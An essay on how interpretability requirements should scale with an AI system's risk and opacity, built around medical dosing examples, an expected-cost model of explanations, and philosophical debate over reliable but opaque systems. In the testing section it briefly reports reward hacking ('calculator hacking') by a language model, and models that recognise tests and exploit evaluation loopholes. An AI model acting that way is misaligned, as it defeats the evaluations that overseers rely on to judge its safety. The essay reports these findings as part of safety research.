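# How interpretability requirements scale with an AI system's risk and opacity

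## What risk, opacity and explanation mean here

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system produces its outputs. Its opposite, opacity, is the degree to which they cannot tell how or why it produces them. Much of the research on reducing opacity is called explainable AI. A common view in that field is that people need to understand a system more when its errors can do more harm and when its workings are harder to see.

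In one invented case, a film recommender offers a war film to someone who watches only comedies, and gives no reason. The viewer notices within minutes and picks something else. In another, a hospital dosing tool recommends the standard dose of capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug, and also gives no reason. The body converts capecitabine into the active drug fluorouracil, more than 80% of which is normally broken down by the enzyme DPD, but this patient lacks DPD. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)*, patients with no DPD activity can die from the treatment, and doctors should test for the relevant gene variants first unless treatment cannot wait.

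Neither user can see why the system chose as it did. The viewer hardly needs to, because they can spot the mistake by watching the film and lose only a few minutes. The doctor can't tell from the dose that it is wrong, because the same dose is right for most patients. By the time side effects show the mistake, the drug is already in the patient's body. If the doctor had seen a list of the inputs behind the recommendation, they might have noticed that the gene test was missing.

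CURATE.AI, a system for personalising chemotherapy doses, is one tool of this general kind. Tan, Teo and colleagues (2021) set out the plan for a pilot trial of it in *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*. But routine use of AI in chemotherapy remains limited, and a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, lists poor interpretability as one of the things that limit clinicians' confidence.

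### Where opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection. A company or state may deliberately keep a system's workings secret. People may lack the technical knowledge to understand those workings even when they are free to look. Opacity can also come from the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

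An audit or a court order can end secrecy, and training or a plainer explanation can make up for missing knowledge, but none of these does much about scale. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the hand-written rules that had led it to a diagnosis, whereas a neural network has no such rules. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers reach high accuracy largely by trial and error, adjusting settings and retraining, and end up with no human-written algorithm that an engineer could trace from input to output.

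A system's opacity depends partly on who is looking at it. The doctor with the dosing tool may face all three sources of opacity: the vendor's trade secrets, the doctor's own limited knowledge of statistics, and the size of the model. The engineer who built the tool faces only the last. Even engineers struggle to understand large language models, and researchers have begun to measure the extent of the problem.

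### Risk and stakes

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, which includes whether the harm is reversible. Stakes are the severity part of risk, or how much someone can gain or lose from a single decision. A dosing tool that makes a serious error for one patient in ten thousand has a low probability of harm but very high stakes.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define risk in much the same way, as expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm, and so as a safety issue, only if its cost is high enough. They distinguish risk from epistemic uncertainty, which in their usage means not knowing the probabilities. A roulette player knows the odds and so faces only risk, while a doctor who applies a model to a patient unlike anyone in its training data faces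 both, and the model's average accuracy on past patients is a poor guide to this one. In their scheme, interpretability helps with this uncertainty because someone who can read a model's rules can remove those that look likely to fail on new cases, without knowing how often such cases will occur.

### Kinds of explanation, and who they are for

An explanation is information given to a particular person about why a system produced an output or how it works in general. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers and found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean, or on whether they differ. The most important distinction is between the information and the understanding it should produce, since a person can receive an explanation and understand no more than before.

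A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation describes the whole system. A rejected loan applicant usually wants a local explanation, but an investigator looking for bias across thousands of applications wants a global one. Global explanations can also make missing inputs easier to notice. In the capecitabine case, a local explanation might list the patient's weight, age and kidney function as the factors behind the dose. Those factors are all sensible, but the doctor would still have to notice that something was missing. A description of the whole tool, including every input it can take, would make it much clearer that the tool could not take a DPD result.

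Explanations also differ in how they relate to the system's calculation. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate method. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short scoring rule, is simple enough that people can follow its calculation directly. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, use *faithfulness* to mean how closely an explanation's logic resembles the system's. A short scoring rule is faithful because it is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation can be unfaithful even when it is clear and persuasive. Simplicity is a matter of degree, however. Rosenfeld and Richardson point out that even a decision tree, usually considered a readable model, becomes unreadable when it grows to thousands of rules.

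Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on a model made of rules that people could inspect. By reading the rules, the team found that some of the useful predictors reflected contracts under which staff of an acquired company had agreed to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the historical data but would not hold in future, and using it would have raised the model's accuracy score on that data. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that insisting on models people can inspect may somewhat reduce measured accuracy. They also argue that explaining a complex model afterwards does not give the same protection, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

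The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this a general recommendation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that decisions that deeply affect people's lives, as in medicine and criminal justice, should use interpretable models instead of explanations of black box models. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues complained that review papers had universally failed to distinguish the two approaches. This makes it hard to tell which approach a given piece of evidence supports.

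The right explanation also depends on who receives it. For the dosing tool, the doctor is the user, the patient is the person affected, the vendor's engineers are the developers, and a government agency is the regulator. For the film recommender, the user and the affected person are the same. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) contrasts ordinary users, who need a simple explanation with little detail about the processing, with developers, who need a complete and precise account to validate the model. The affected person is often the least prepared of the four. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that people subject to automated decisions tend to be novices in AI, and asks what they would need to know to decide whether a high-risk system should be adopted. A regulator may want proof that the system as a whole obeys the law, rather than an explanation of any single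 output. *Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions* (2022) sensibly recommends that people planning a system settle which of these groups need an explanation before deciding what kind to build.

### When people need an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known account of when AI systems don't need explanation. Explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated it in real applications well enough to trust the system's decision, even if the system is imperfect. The paper's examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

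The aircraft system suggests that high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation, since few errors are worse than a mid-air collision. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need comes from incompleteness, which means that something important is missing from the formal statement of the problem, so nobody can optimise for it or test for it directly. For instance, a clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment, or a system may be so complex that nobody can list all the situations in which it might fail. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty that can be quantified. Engineers who know a missile's position only roughly can still calculate the margin of error, and an explanation would not add to that.

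Either exemption would be hard to justify for AI dosing tools today. Their errors have consequences, and they have had little validation in practice. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, a 2026 review of drugs with a small gap between effective and toxic doses, found that most studies had measured models' predictive accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

Both exemptions leave open who can do without an explanation. Passengers may not need to know how collision avoidance works, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that the aviation company has to stay in control of every situation that might arise, and that even a postal sorter needs debugging. Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* first gives the film recommender as a system that may need no explanation, since a mistake has no serious consequences, but later says that interpretability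 is valuable to the people who develop and repair it. The exemptions therefore apply best to users and the public, since developers can use explanations to deal with faults at any level of risk.

Rosenfeld and Richardson classify explanations of a system as not helpful, beneficial or critical, depending mostly on how a human and a machine share the work. An explanation is not helpful when a person steers a robot entirely by remote control, because there is nothing to explain, or when the machine acts alone and the reason for its choice is obvious. It is beneficial when the system would run just as well without it but somebody learns something useful from it, as when medical researchers want to study a trusted diagnostic black box. It is critical when the machine's job is to support a decision that a person makes, as in medical diagnosis or search and rescue.

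A system's level on this scale does not always match how dangerous it is, because "critical" here means critical to the task, and the task may be harmless. Rosenfeld and Richardson place tutoring software at the critical level because its purpose is to give hints, although a bad hint injures nobody. They also give a recommender that uses a well-established method as a case where no explanation is needed, but elsewhere they group recommenders with health care and rescue robots as systems that require deep trust and should be transparent.

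### Risk set against opacity

Risk and opacity vary independently, so there are four combinations to consider.

| | Low opacity | High opacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | A shop's list of products that customers often buy together | A film recommender built on a large neural network |
| **High risk** | The Calvert formula for carboplatin doses | A language model asked for drug doses for patients with failing kidneys |

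The bottom row contains two ways of tackling similar medical problems. Carboplatin is a chemotherapy drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, and doctors have long set its dose with a formula published in 1989. As Caires, Costalonga and Costa e Silva (2026), in *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity*, give it:

dose (mg) = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate + 25)

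With a target exposure of 5 and a filtration rate of 60 millilitres per minute, the dose is 425 mg. If the hospital wrongly estimates the rate at 90, the dose comes out at 575 mg, about a third too much. Such errors happen even though anyone can follow the arithmetic. Many hospitals estimate the filtration rate from a blood test, and the equation they use most often tends to overestimate it. Caires and colleagues cite a study of 292 patients in which those whose dose was more than 15% above the figure from a better estimate died within 90 days at roughly three times the rate of the others. With so few patients, the true ratio could be close to one or nearly ten. Caires and colleagues also report that for almost 30 years after the formula appeared, weak study designs prevented anyone from properly validating the estimates that go into it. Researchers could see from the formula where to look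 for the fault, but they still needed measurements to find it.

The source of an error is harder to find in a language model, because there may be no single input to correct. *User Beware*, a 2026 case series, found language models inaccurate and inconsistent when asked about doses for patients with kidney impairment. A language model generates text by sampling from learned probabilities. Unless someone constrains it to do the calculation, it approximates a dose from patterns in its training text, and the same question can produce a meaningfully different dose the second time.

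Risk also depends as much on how a system is used as on the system itself. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) lists AI assistants and recommenders as limited risk and medical diagnostics as high risk. An assistant moves from limited to high risk when a doctor asks it about a dose.

### The claim

A lack of understanding is a usability problem when the user loses time or satisfaction, or makes a slightly worse choice, and can recover from it. It becomes a safety problem when it can let a seriously harmful fault go unnoticed until it does damage. Telling the two apart takes judgment. For example, Varshney and Alemzadeh don't call it a safety issue when an advertising algorithm shows someone a worse-paid job than it might have, because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. Someone concerned about the algorithm's effect on a whole group of job seekers could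 reasonably disagree.

The claim to be tested is that the need for interpretability rises with risk and with opacity, so that interpretability is a usability matter in the film recommender but a safety concern in the dosing tool or a powerful language model. Beaudouin and colleagues (2020) state in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that greater potential harm probably calls for more explanation. The certification catalogue requires more explanation for riskier systems, with the most leniency for low-risk ones such as spam filters. Some users seem to agree. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the problems that people report with chatbots, complaints about unexplained or impractical outputs made up only 1.23% of the total, and explanations became important to many users only when the stakes were high and they had to verify an answer.

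In this claim, risk determines how well people ought to understand a system, while opacity determines how far short of that they fall and how hard the gap is to close. Whether closing the gap is worth the effort in a particular case has to be judged separately. The claim assumes that a person who receives an explanation will catch faults that would otherwise get through. If that is false, high risk may still justify more testing or a second check by a colleague, but it gives no safety reason to demand explanations.

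## Why the value of an explanation depends on the harm an error can do

A small expected-cost model makes it easier to see how much rests on that assumption. It is only an illustration and uses invented numbers throughout. For a single decision, let

- *p* be the probability that the system's output is wrong
- *q* be the net share of errors that people catch because of the explanation
- *L* be the loss from an error that nobody catches
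- *s* be the direct benefit to the user, such as satisfaction or learning
- *c* be the cost of producing and reading the explanation

The value of the explanation is then:

value = *pqL* + *s* − *c*

*q* is a net figure because an explanation can also reassure people about an output they would otherwise have questioned. If it makes them miss more errors than it helps them catch, *q* is negative.

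Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, each explanation costs 50 cents, and explanations let people catch a fifth of the errors. The explanations then prevent one error in every hundred decisions (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). If the user gets no direct benefit from them, they are worth their cost only if an uncaught error costs more than $50.

| Case | *L* | *q* | *pqL* | Value if *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
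| Film | $5 | 0.2 | $0.05 | −$0.45 |
| Break-even | $50 | 0.2 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Drug dose | $20,000 | 0.2 | $200 | $199.50 |
| Drug dose, misleading explanation | $20,000 | −0.05 | −$50 | −$50.50 |

For the film, the explanation is worth giving only if the viewer gets more than 45 cents' worth of satisfaction or learning from it. For the drug dose, it is worth $199.50 even if the doctor gets nothing from it except fewer errors. Almost all the value comes from *s* in the film recommender, which makes explanation a usability matter there, and from *pqL* in the dosing tool, which makes it a safety concern.

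But if the explanation makes doctors miss an extra 5% of errors, it loses $50.50 per dose. An equally misleading explanation of a film would lose about 51 cents, nearly all of which is the cost of providing it. High stakes magnify an explanation's effect, good or bad, so they are a reason to find out what *q* is before relying on one.

### How an explanation can do harm

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes two defects that could push *q* below zero. An explanation may be unfaithful to the model, or unstable, meaning that the same model and data can produce a different explanation the next time. A doctor who reads that a model based a dose on the patient's weight and kidney function may stop looking for a missing gene test, even if that explanation is wrong.

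Bad explanations can also make people distrust and reject correct outputs. The formula leaves out this harm, which could be large because most outputs are correct. If the explanation leads doctors to overrule 1% of the correct doses, and each of those mistakes also costs $20,000, the loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $190 per decision, nearly as much as the $200 gained by catching errors.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman give a more general version of the calculation in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). They define the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference between people's expected payoff with it and without it, which covers wrongly overruled outputs as well as missed errors. This value can be negative, and they found both positive and negative effects when they reanalysed two earlier experiments.

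They also prove that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation computed from a model's inputs and its prediction, because someone who had both, and knew exactly how they related to the truth, could work out anything the explanation contained. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who have not extracted everything from the information in front of them. That includes every real doctor, but it also means that *q* depends on the reader as much as on the explanation, so a value measured with engineers may not hold for nurses.

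Guo and colleagues suggest that, before any trial with people, developers can measure how much an ideal reasoner would gain from looking at each case instead of making the same choice every time. In their example, a physician uses hospital records and chest X-rays to decide whether to order a biopsy, and the gain was roughly 25% of the value of the best fixed choice. This potential gain depends only on the decision, not on the explanation. If it is small, even an excellent explanation can do little to help someone who already does as well as the best fixed choice.

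The formula also treats *q* and *L* as independent, which is probably wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) assumes that people weigh the effort of a task against what they gain by getting it right, and predicts that they will follow wrong outputs less often when a correct answer pays more. If people also read explanations more carefully when more is at stake, the value of an explanation grows faster than the stakes do. But a doctor who is worried about a dose may check it by other means, which leaves fewer errors to catch with the explanation.

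### Weighing explanations against their cost

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin and colleagues set the level of explanation by a similar comparison of costs and benefits. Designers first establish the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system needs explanations to operate, for example to pass safety certification. Next they look at the available explanation techniques. They then choose how much to explain about single outputs and about the whole system, so that social benefits exceed social costs by as much as possible. The paper suggests scoring costs and benefits as low, medium or high when they can't be quantified.

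They contrast an investigation into a serious accident, where a detailed explanation is well worth producing, with someone wondering why Netflix recommended a series. The accident doesn't fit the formula well, since the explanation comes too late to prevent that loss. The explanation's value lies in preventing later accidents, so it depends on how many more decisions the system will make.

Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost: designing the explanation, losing accuracy, storing records of decisions, exposing trade secrets, conflicting with other aims such as security, committing to a rule that may not suit future cases, and slowing innovation. Several of these can't be counted as a flat 50 cents per decision. Design is largely a one-off expense, so if it costs $1 million for the dosing tool, users need to make about 5,000 dosing decisions before the explanation pays for itself.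 *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) notes that a developer may be unable to afford the investment even when the benefits would justify it. It adds that most technology does low-stakes, mundane work most of the time, and that AI is unlikely to be an exception.

A loss of accuracy is harder to deal with because it raises *p*, and so costs more as the stakes rise. A post hoc explanation doesn't change *p*, but replacing an opaque model with one that people can read may raise it. Suppose the opaque dosing model is wrong 5% of the time and its readable replacement 6.25% of the time. If people catch a fifth of the replacement's errors, 5% of doses are still wrong, which is no improvement. This break-even point is the same whether an error costs $50 or $20,000.

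Detecting money laundering may be a real case of this problem. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers make up 1–2% of global GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money under existing controls. Banks give explainability as one reason for not adopting more accurate AI. Requiring fully explainable models could therefore do great harm, even though the stakes are high. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which restates the cost-benefit view, predicts that the conflict between explainability and performance will ease as developers build explanation into new methods.

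Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, offers public-sector teams a simpler guideline. A system will probably need fewer interpretability resources if it is not safety-critical, does not directly affect people's lives and does not process potentially sensitive social and demographic data. Leslie contrasts software that sorts handwritten staff feedback forms with software that sorts safety risks at a security checkpoint, and a model that ranks applicants at a licensing agency with one that ranks patients in an emergency department.

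Safety-critical systems and systems that directly affect people's lives tend to have a high *L*, so the guideline largely agrees with the formula. The condition about sensitive data fits the formula less well. A film recommender that used viewers' ethnicity would fail this condition, although each bad recommendation would cost only $5. Leslie worries that such data may reflect discrimination, and a slight bias can do serious harm when a system repeats it across millions of people.

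For high-impact systems, Leslie recommends readable techniques such as decision trees where possible, and says they perform very well in many cases. But the most effective methods for classifying images are likely to be opaque, so the security checkpoint may have both high stakes and a strong reason to use an opaque model. Leslie would allow one only if the team had thoroughly considered its risks and had additional tools that could explain it well enough for the setting.

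### How opacity hides the error rate

So far the model has treated *p* as known. In practice developers estimate it by testing, and the estimate holds only for the conditions they tested. If a system is opaque, people have little warning of under which other conditions its error rate will jump.

Suppose that 2% of the patients in a trial of the dosing tool have failing kidneys, and that the tool is wrong for 54% of them but for only 4% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 5%. At a hospital where 10% of patients have failing kidneys, the same tool would have an error rate of 9%. The overall rate also doesn't show which patients are in most danger. The expected loss from an unchecked dose is $10,800 for patients with failing kidneys and $800 for everyone else. A doctor who could see that the tool ignored kidney function would know which doses to check before anyone had counted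 the errors.

Beaudouin and colleagues criticise average test accuracy for the same reason. They mention an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the background, and so may mistake a dog in the snow for a wolf. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, can expose this reliance on snow. They also describe a remedy other than explanation, "safety cages", which detect inputs unlike the training data and pass them to a procedure that doesn't use machine learning.

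Relying on the wrong cue is a general problem. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, models usually perform much worse when the conditions of use change, and nothing in ordinary training stops them from relying on a feature that is merely correlated with the right answer.

Benchmarks can miss large changes in language models too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. The report also says that techniques for explaining such a model's outputs remain unreliable and can mislead. Opacity therefore makes *p* less certain, which gives people more reason to want an explanation, but it also makes an explanation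 with a high *q* harder to produce.

### When testing can stand in for understanding

Testing works best as a substitute for explanation when testers can run many trials in the conditions of actual use, recognise the errors, and correct them before they do serious damage. A film company can release its recommender and count the bad recommendations. If 500 of the first 10,000 are bad, viewers lose $2,500 in total and the company has a good estimate of *p*. The same experiment with drug doses would cost $10 million, and some of the patients might die. Irreversible harm both raises *L* and rules out the cheapest way of measuring *p*. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of aircraft collision avoidance suggests that validation can still be possible when the stakes are high, but mistakes in validation then do more harm.

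Rare errors are hard to count in testing. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the expected number of failures in a random test is the number of trials multiplied by the probability of failure. If a language model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a test with 10,000 prompts will miss it about nine times in ten, yet ten million uses would produce about 100 cases. Beaudouin and colleagues note that people are more likely to place undue confidence in a system as it becomes more reliable, so users may not be watching for these cases either.

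Eshra and colleagues avoid the counting problem by approaching the rare event in stages. Their method keeps the prompts that produce the most severe responses, generates new prompts near them, and repeats the process, then multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Five stages of one in ten, for example, would give a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals, they could estimate how often a model produced excessively long text. But the result applies only to the artificial prompts the method generates, and they warn against treating it as an estimate for real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test queries to the scale of a full deployment, which requires assumptions about how well those queries represent the extreme cases.

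Testing can fail when conditions change, even if testers have plenty of realistic data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted cases of misbehaviour. Over 60 comparisons, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. This is good evidence that testing can predict a lot about a model that nobody fully understands.

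Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

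An error of that size can change whether an explanation is worth providing. Suppose a dosing tool had those predicted and actual error rates, with *q* at 0.2 and *L* at $20,000 as before. At the predicted rate, an explanation would prevent about 7 cents of loss per decision, which is less than its 50-cent cost. At the actual rate, it would prevent $1.41 and be worth providing.

Even a very large test may be uninformative if the system behaves differently during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. More trials of the same kind would then make the estimate of *p* more precise but not more accurate. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in these replays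 as in real use.

### What the model leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A vendor may pay for the explanation, but the patient suffers the wrong dose. If the vendor expects to bear less than 0.25% of the loss, through lawsuits for instance, it saves money by leaving out an explanation that is worth $199.50 to everyone combined. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that suppliers and customers often ignore such harms, and that regulation is needed to produce the right amount of explanation. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that many harms from AI fall on third parties and that legal liability for them remains unclear.

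Adding up losses also makes one $20,000 error count the same as 4,000 disappointing films. If the error killed someone, many people would reject that comparison and give severe and irreversible harm more weight than its expected cost implies.

An explanation can matter even if it prevents no errors. It may help establish who was responsible for a wrong dose. A rejected loan applicant may have a right to reasons even if the rejection was correct, but under the formula those reasons would have value only through the satisfaction or learning they bring.

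## The dispute over whether a reliable system also needs to be understood

Some philosophers see no reason to require that anyone understand a dosing tool if it picks the right dose more often than doctors do. Others reply that an accurate tool can still lead to bad decisions, or that institutions owe people reasons even for correct decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, draws on both replies and argues that people must be able to explain the final decision, which leaves some room for opaque AI.

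These arguments also differ on how the need for explanation relates to risk. That need might rise steadily with risk, apply only above some threshold, or depend on something else. A steady rise would fully support the claim that riskier systems need more interpretability, while a threshold would support a rougher version of it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against a general interpretability requirement in medicine. According to London, structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, makes the same point in Stanford HAI's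 *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Shah says that 4,900 drugs are in routine use, that nobody fully knows how most of them work, and that doctors use them because trials have shown a benefit.

A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed and expose patients to needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute this in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

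In the expected-cost model, whether London or those who want explanations are right depends on how much less accurate the readable model is and how many errors people catch by reading it. High stakes alone don't settle the dispute, because they increase the harm from lost accuracy and the benefit of catching errors equally.

London's most difficult case is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which is why more of them survive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needed care.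 He would restrict each model to the exact task on which it has proved accurate.

That remedy works only if somebody realises that these are different tasks. A hospital could easily take "low risk of death" to mean "safe to send home", and a test on past patients would not reveal the mistake, since most asthma patients had received intensive care. Someone who read the simpler model's weights would see an odd one for asthma and could ask about it. London also wants prospective trials before hospitals adopt a model. These might reveal the problem, but only after some patients had gone without the care they needed.

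### Belief in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more detailed account of what could replace understanding. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people have good reason to believe a system's results if the process that produces them is trustworthy most of the time. In their example, medical staff can believe that a chemotherapy tool called "dose-AI" gives the right dose because the tool is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculation.

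They describe four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model, and look at the system's record of success and failure. Experts can also assess the system. Expert knowledge rules out some systems that do well in tests. Buijsman gives the example of a program that infers criminality from photographs of faces, which would fail whatever its technical accuracy, because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

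Durán and Jongsma also criticise the use of one algorithm to explain another. A doctor who sees a heatmap or decision tree that supposedly describes an opaque model needs a reason to believe the description, and the algorithm that produced it may be just as opaque. This is a serious problem for post hoc explanations, but it doesn't affect a short scoring rule, which needs no second algorithm. They only question such models by asking whether making AI interpretable would defeat the purpose of having it.

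Being right most of the time is a weak standard for treating an individual patient. A doctor may have good reason to trust a dosing tool in general but little reason to trust the dose it gives a patient who lacks the enzyme DPD.

A system's reliability can also decline over time. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still treats living there as a warning sign. It therefore overdiagnoses people from the area, and some have surgery they don't need. Unnecessary operations are hard to identify afterwards, and Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose the fault. But anyone who could see that the model used patients' addresses might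 have asked whether living in the area still raised the risk. They add that this is one way algorithms differ from aspirin, whose mechanism stays the same over time.

Even a justified belief doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to interpret the results and discuss the options with patients. Véliz and colleagues object that an opaque recommendation may contain a judgement, such as how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma suggest that tools should rank several suitable treatments instead of recommending one, but a ranking can contain the same hidden judgements.

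The two sides are closer than they first appear. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that doctors should at least understand a system's input data and be able to judge whether its outputs are reasonable, but need not understand the calculation itself. A doctor who met this standard would know whether the dosing tool could accept a DPD result as input.

Reliabilism suggests that people should demand stronger evidence of reliability as risk rises, since an error rate that nobody would mind in a film recommender could be lethal in a dosing tool. It gives no reason why the need for explanation should also rise with risk.

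### Meeting the same aims by other means

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the aims behind interpretability don't require it. According to Buijsman, Krishnan considers three of them. One is to give decision-makers a justification for using a system's outputs, which Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, thinks reliability provides. Another is to prevent discrimination, which auditors can detect by comparing outcomes across groups, without seeing inside the model. The third is to reconcile a person's judgement with a conflicting output from the system, and Krishnan thinks knowing which features the system used is enough for that.

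The argument about discrimination is often right. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes a program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless better than dermatologists do, but performs poorly on dark skin. Listing the reasons for its classifications wouldn't reveal this problem, because skin colour isn't one of them, but counting its errors by skin colour would.

However, counting does not always show what has gone wrong. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a flu outbreak in which a rule of treating the sickest people first leaves Black patients four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The White patients may be sicker, or the method of measuring sickness may miss it more often in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, but only the second would clearly be a fault. Investigators could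 tell which case it was by re-examining the patients, so even here they might not need to understand the model.

Krishnan's answer about disagreement is less convincing. Buijsman points out that people's decisions have improved little or not at all when experimenters have shown them which features most affected a system's output.

Krishnan's substitutes don't depend on the level of risk. If auditors can find bias in a low-risk system by comparing outcomes, they can find it the same way in a high-risk one, although more people may suffer serious harm before there are enough outcomes to compare.

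### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

London's argument matters only where the most accurate model is also opaque. Cynthia Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, argues that they are often as accurate as opaque ones. If so, a hospital can often use an interpretable model without making more errors.

The research partly supports Rudin. Buijsman cites four papers from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, and concludes that they do not show a clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. Babic and colleagues cite one of the same papers, by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, to argue that in some cases there may be no simple model that performs as well as a complex one. The two readings are compatible, since there may be no general trade-off even if particular tasks have a severe one.

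How well a simple model works seems to depend largely on the kind of data. A widely used calculator estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from nine main facts, such as age, blood pressure and smoking history. Shah explains in the Stanford HAI article that it only multiplies and adds. Babic and colleagues favour simple models of this kind for critical decisions, but say they are difficult to build for text and images. A simple model can match a complex one when a few quantities capture most of what matters in the data. Such quantities often exist but can be hard to find.

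Evgeniou, who has written about medical AI with Babic and Cohen, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that opaque models were by far the most accurate in medical imaging, but that their advantage tended to be small on less complex datasets. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the same pattern.

A chemotherapy dose often depends on only a few numbers, so a developer who wants to calculate it with an opaque model should have to show that an interpretable one does worse. The developer can easily compare the two by testing them on the same patients. Nobody has an interpretable substitute of similar ability for a language model that answers open-ended questions, so following Rudin's advice would in practice mean not using such a model for high-stakes decisions.

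Rudin's recommendation sets a threshold because it applies only to high-stakes decisions. How hard it is to follow depends mainly on the data, not the risk, so if two systems are equally dangerous, one may still be much harder to replace with an interpretable model than the other.

### Which decisions call for reasons

Robbins also ties the requirement to harm, but objects to demanding explanations from a system just because it is AI. According to Robbins, the need for an explanation comes from the harm that a decision can do, whoever or whatever makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing, and it would be absurd to require that children be explainable in general. Likewise, a program that plays the board game Go doesn't need to explain its moves. Neither does one that flags a card payment as possible fraud, since the customer can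 confirm the payment.

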